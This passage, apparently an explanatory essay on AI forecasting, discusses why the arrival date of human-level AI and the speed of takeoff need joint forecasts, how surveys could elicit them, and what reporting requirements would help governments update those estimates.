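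Date and speed need separate forecasts even though they depend on each other, because how much AI speeds up research doesn't determine both. The forecaster gives a total chance of 25% to the two combinations that break the pattern. Her 10% for an early, slower takeoff could reflect Davidson's wide gap, with useful AI arriving long before AGI. Her 15% for a late, fast takeoff could reflect Kokotajlo's worry about accumulated computing power. A government would need different plans for each, and a single measure of research speed wouldn't distinguish them.

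Surveys could collect joint forecasts of date and speed without much extra work. After asking for the chance of human-level AI by 2032, they could ask the same person how long takeoff would last if human-level AI arrived by then, and if it arrived later. AI Impacts instead asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist "at some point", so their answers don't show how the speed they expect depends on the date.

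New measurements would then change different parts of the table. Evidence that AI had doubled the speed of research would raise the chance of an early date and probably that of a fast takeoff too. Evidence that a new generation of AI can't be developed in less than several months would lower the chance of a fast takeoff while leaving the date almost unchanged. The September paper recommends that governments require AI companies to report their rate of progress and the share of research they have automated, which would help provide the first kind of evidence. To get the second, governments would also need to ask how long each generation took to develop and which steps AI had failed to shorten.
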